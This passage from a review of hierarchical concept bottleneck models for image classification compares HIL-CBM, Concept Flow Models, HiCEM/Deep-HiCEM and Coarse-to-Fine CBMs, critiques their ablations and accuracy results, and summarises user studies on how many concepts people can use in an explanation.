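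| One level | 71.95% | 74.31% |
| One level, enlarged concept list | 72.09% | 74.39% |
| Two levels, neither consistency loss | 72.03% | 73.90% |
| Two levels, visual consistency only | 72.74% | 74.80% |
| Two levels, semantic consistency only | 74.90% | 74.75% |
| Two levels, both losses | 75.54% | 75.35% |

The enlarged list hardly helped, so Xie and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the hierarchical structure. But the third row shows that two levels alone don't help either. Most of the gain on ImageNet appears when the semantic consistency loss is added, and the versions without that loss also skip the joint training in step 5. This training adjusts the remaining weights without the penalty from step 4, which might improve accuracy even in a one-level model. Giving the one-level model the same training would show how much the hierarchy contributes.

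### What the raters compared

Xie and colleagues showed 50 online raters explanations from HIL-CBM and the one-level Label-Free CBM for 35 random ImageNet pictures. The raters scored how much each explanation helped them understand the classification, from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 and Label-Free CBM 2.85. About half of the helpfulness ratings for HIL-CBM were 4 or 5, compared with a third for Label-Free CBM. Accuracy ratings were almost the same as helpfulness ratings, averaging 3.38 for HIL-CBM and 2.84 for Label-Free CBM.

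This is a moderate difference, a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The paper reports no significance test. The percentages are consistent with 1,750 ratings per model, one for each combination of rater and picture, which would be more than enough if the ratings were independent. But ratings of the same picture tend to be correlated, as do ratings by the same person, so a few pictures with especially poor explanations could account for part of the gap. The raters also judged how helpful an explanation seemed, without having to use it to predict what the model would do or to catch its mistakes.

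Xie and colleagues justify their two levels by citing the work of Rosch and colleagues and arguing that people usually identify a thing at the basic level first. That is a good reason to tell a lay reader that a picture shows a dog. But HIL-CBM takes its general categories from GPT-4 or, for CIFAR-100, from the dataset, and many of them aren't basic. CIFAR-100's groups include "aquatic mammals", and GPT-4's 70 bird groups are all narrower than "bird". The version trained on birds therefore can't produce the paper's example of a natural explanation, which begins "This is a bird".

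The paper's claim that "animal" is too hard to see is also doubtful, since people in the rapid experiments spotted animals faster than dogs.

The user study also compares two levels with one, so it can't show that the basic level is the right upper level. Raters may have liked the extra category, the longer explanation or the general features, and "canine" or "animal" might have worked as well as "dog". A test of the basic level would have to change only the upper category and keep the amount of text the same.

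### A less accurate reason for "dog"

HIL-CBM could also find the general category by looking up the one that contains its specific answer. On ImageNet, this gives the right category for 87.8% of pictures, compared with 81.5% for the general classifier. Given how often HIL-CBM's two predictions disagree, these figures imply that the general classifier was right in at most 30% of the disagreements. On birds, the lookup is right for 84.3% of pictures and the general classifier for 83.1%. BioCLIP 2 showed the same pattern on plants.

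The explanation that the picture shows a dog because it has fur and four legs therefore comes from the less accurate predictor. Looking up "dog" from the label "Tibetan mastiff" would be more accurate, but it would not use the general features.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a person can correct the general category when it is wrong and then restrict the specific classifier to classes within the corrected category. This makes sense when the person knows the right category. If the model restricted the specific classifier using its own general prediction, it would sometimes rule out a breed that it had identified correctly.

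Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Models avoid this split by making the general decision part of the specific one. They build a tree by repeatedly merging the classes whose pictures have the most similar CLIP representations, then remove branching points that separate very similar groups. A language model names the branches. Each branching point has its own small set of concepts, which the model uses only to choose between the branches below. Leaving aside a learned adjustment for each class, the probability of a class is the product of the choices that lead to it:

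P(collie) = P(animal) × P(dog, given animal) × P(collie, given dog)

If these probabilities are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, the model gives "collie" a probability of 0.60, and a reader can see that most of the doubt concerns the breed. The list of concepts at the branching point between dogs and cats can leave out car doors, so they needn't influence that choice. Wang and Paschke report that the models match the accuracy of one-level models with the same total number of concepts and rely less on irrelevant concepts.

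However, the tree does not necessarily contain a basic level. Its branches follow similarity in CLIP and get names only afterward. The number of remaining levels depends on how many branching points the researcher removes.

### Finding apples inside "fruit"

These models all need a list of concepts for every level. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) start with labels for general concepts only and try to discover the specific ones. Their method, Concept Splitting, begins with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector instead of a single score. A model trained only to detect vegetables may still produce different "vegetable" vectors for onions and carrots. This extra information would count as leakage in an ordinary bottleneck, but Concept Splitting tries to turn it into named concepts.

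To split "vegetables", Hill and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors from all the pictures in which the model detects vegetables. Each feature becomes a possible sub-concept, and the pictures that activate it become its positive examples. The researchers then train a new model, HiCEM, on both the original and the discovered concepts.

Twenty volunteers, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, checked some of the automatically named concepts found on ImageNet. They accepted 68% of the names as examples of the parent concept or as the same thing, compared with 4% of random words. They agreed that a picture showed the named concept 55% of the time, compared with 1% for random pictures. These controls show that the names are related to the concepts, but not that they have the right granularity. A feature for sailing boats might pass as "ships", because a random picture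 is unlikely to show another kind of ship.

*Digging Deeper*, a later paper (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), extends the method to a third level. Its hierarchical autoencoder has a dictionary of 4,096 features, each with its own dictionary of 512 finer ones. As in Tree SAE, a finer feature can be active only if its parent is. The resulting model, Deep-HiCEM, represents all three levels.

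They tested it on computer-generated pictures of kitchens, where the task is to name a recipe from the ingredients shown. The pictures are labelled only as containing fruit, and the method has to discover "apple" and then "red apple". Fruit, apple and red apple happen to match the superordinate, basic and subordinate levels of the 1976 experiments. The table shows accuracy on the final task, such as naming the recipe or the bird species.

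| Dataset | Ordinary network | One level | Two levels (HiCEM) | Three levels (Deep-HiCEM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 94% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Colored shapes | 89% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Animals | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Birds | 80% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| Kitchens | 63% | 59% | 57% | 58% |

The third level lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with HiCEM. On birds, though, Deep-HiCEM is seven points less accurate than an ordinary network.

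Deep-HiCEM detected both levels of discovered ingredients about equally well. Given one kitchen with an ingredient and one without, the model scored the first higher about 80% of the time at the level of "apple" and 79% at the level of "red apple", where guessing would give 50%. These results don't show whether the basic level has an advantage, because "fruit" had labels during training and the researchers chose the feature for "apple" partly by how well its finer features matched the varieties.

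These scores are also higher than a typical feature's would be, because of how the features were selected. For each ingredient on a prepared list, Hill and colleagues looked for the best-matching feature and counted it only if the match scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The result shows that someone with labels can find many of the expected concepts. Without labels, an expert would have to name each feature by looking at examples, and could choose the wrong level.

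Users can correct Deep-HiCEM at any level. If someone marks "red apple" as present, the model can also mark "apple" and "fruit". In simulated corrections, fixing the original general concepts worked as well as in HiCEM. Fixing the discovered concepts often improved accuracy, but sometimes made no difference or lowered it, particularly on the kitchen pictures. Hill and colleagues suspect that some of the discovered labels are inaccurate or biased. If a feature called "red apple" responds to any round red object, a user who switches it on for an apple tells the classifier only that the picture contains a round red object.

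The rules for corrections can also cause errors. In the two-level HiCEM, marking one sub-concept as present sets its siblings to absent. This works for a digit, which can't be both 4 and 6, but is wrong for a kitchen that contains both onions and carrots.

### Levels that are regions of an image

"Coarse" and "fine" can also refer to how much of a picture a concept describes. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) compares the whole picture with one set of concepts, then cuts it into 16 patches and compares each patch with a set of attributes. The concepts active for the whole picture determine which attributes the model can use for the patches. This is meant to stop a model that has recognized an elephant from listing tusks that are out of view.

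The concepts for the whole picture are the names of the dataset's classes, so the coarse explanation of an Arctic fox can be little more than "Arctic fox". Both levels predict these same specific classes. The hierarchy therefore runs from a whole animal to its parts, rather than from "animal" to "fox" as a taxonomy would.

Linking the levels improved the patch classifier considerably. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58% to 78%, although some of the gain may come from the link itself, since the choice of which attributes to consider already carries information about the class. Panousis and colleagues also checked the selected attributes against human annotations with the Jaccard index:

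J = (attributes on both lists) ÷ (attributes on at least one list)

For individual bird pictures, the index rose from 9.5% for an earlier one-level model to 17.6%, which is still low. If the model and the annotators each assign ten attributes to a picture, an index of 17.6% means they have three in common. The model classified birds from patches with 73% accuracy, even though the attributes it assigned mostly differed from what people saw.

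### How much readers can use

Using multiple levels adds concepts to an explanation, and people can handle only a limited number. In an early study, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Some saw example pictures instead of concepts. The others marked which concepts were present in a picture and then guessed which of four classes a model had predicted. Afterward, participants chose how many concepts they would want in an explanation, knowing that more concepts made it match the model more often.

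| Concepts | Median time per picture | Share of the concepts present that people recognized | Share of people who preferred this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 72% | 28% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61% | 33% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 57% | 21% |

Only 6% of people preferred 64 concepts. People spent more time on longer lists but less on each concept (about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 with 32), so they may have missed some concepts because they were rushing. Longer lists didn't help with predicting the model's answer. Predictions calculated from the concepts people had marked were right 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only example pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts.

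They also found that networks can be worse at recognizing concepts than classes. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 66% for bird species but only 2% for features such as the color of a body part. The comparison somewhat favors species, because the network that recognized them had been trained to do so. Even so, an explanation that identifies a chickadee by its gray back may rely on a feature the network detects much less reliably than the chickadee itself.

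More recent work also suggests that a longer list isn't necessarily more informative. In an example from *Clarity* (2026), one method selected 20 concepts for a picture of a scene, and 10 were correct. Another method selected 54 for the same picture, and 11 were correct. In the paper's human study, participants judged whether a model was right from up to 70 concepts. Models that scored well on the paper's measure of clarity tended to base their decisions on a few relevant features.

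Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They asked 705 people to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, or sparrows into two species, and limited explanations to six concepts. On emails, people were 76% accurate without help, 81% with only the model's answer, and 83% with its answer and concepts, but the difference between the last two wasn't significant. The concepts did help when the model was wrong, raising accuracy from 55% with only its answer to 68%. Across both tasks, they found that concept models helped only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively changed them to see what happened.

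These studies vary the number of concepts or how people can use them, but not how specific the concepts are, so we still don't know whether experts want more specific ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers looking for errors may accept more complicated explanations than the public does, but they didn't test this. Experts recognize specific categories in their field as quickly as basic ones, so a dog breeder may not need the explanation to begin with "dog". The breeder might still prefer a short list. Hill and colleagues say that user studies should examine whether finer corrections make a model more tiring to use.

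The task probably matters too, not only the reader's expertise. In the sparrow experiment, everyone knew that the pictures showed sparrows, so "has feathers" would have helped neither a novice nor an ornithologist, and both needed to know about the striped chest.
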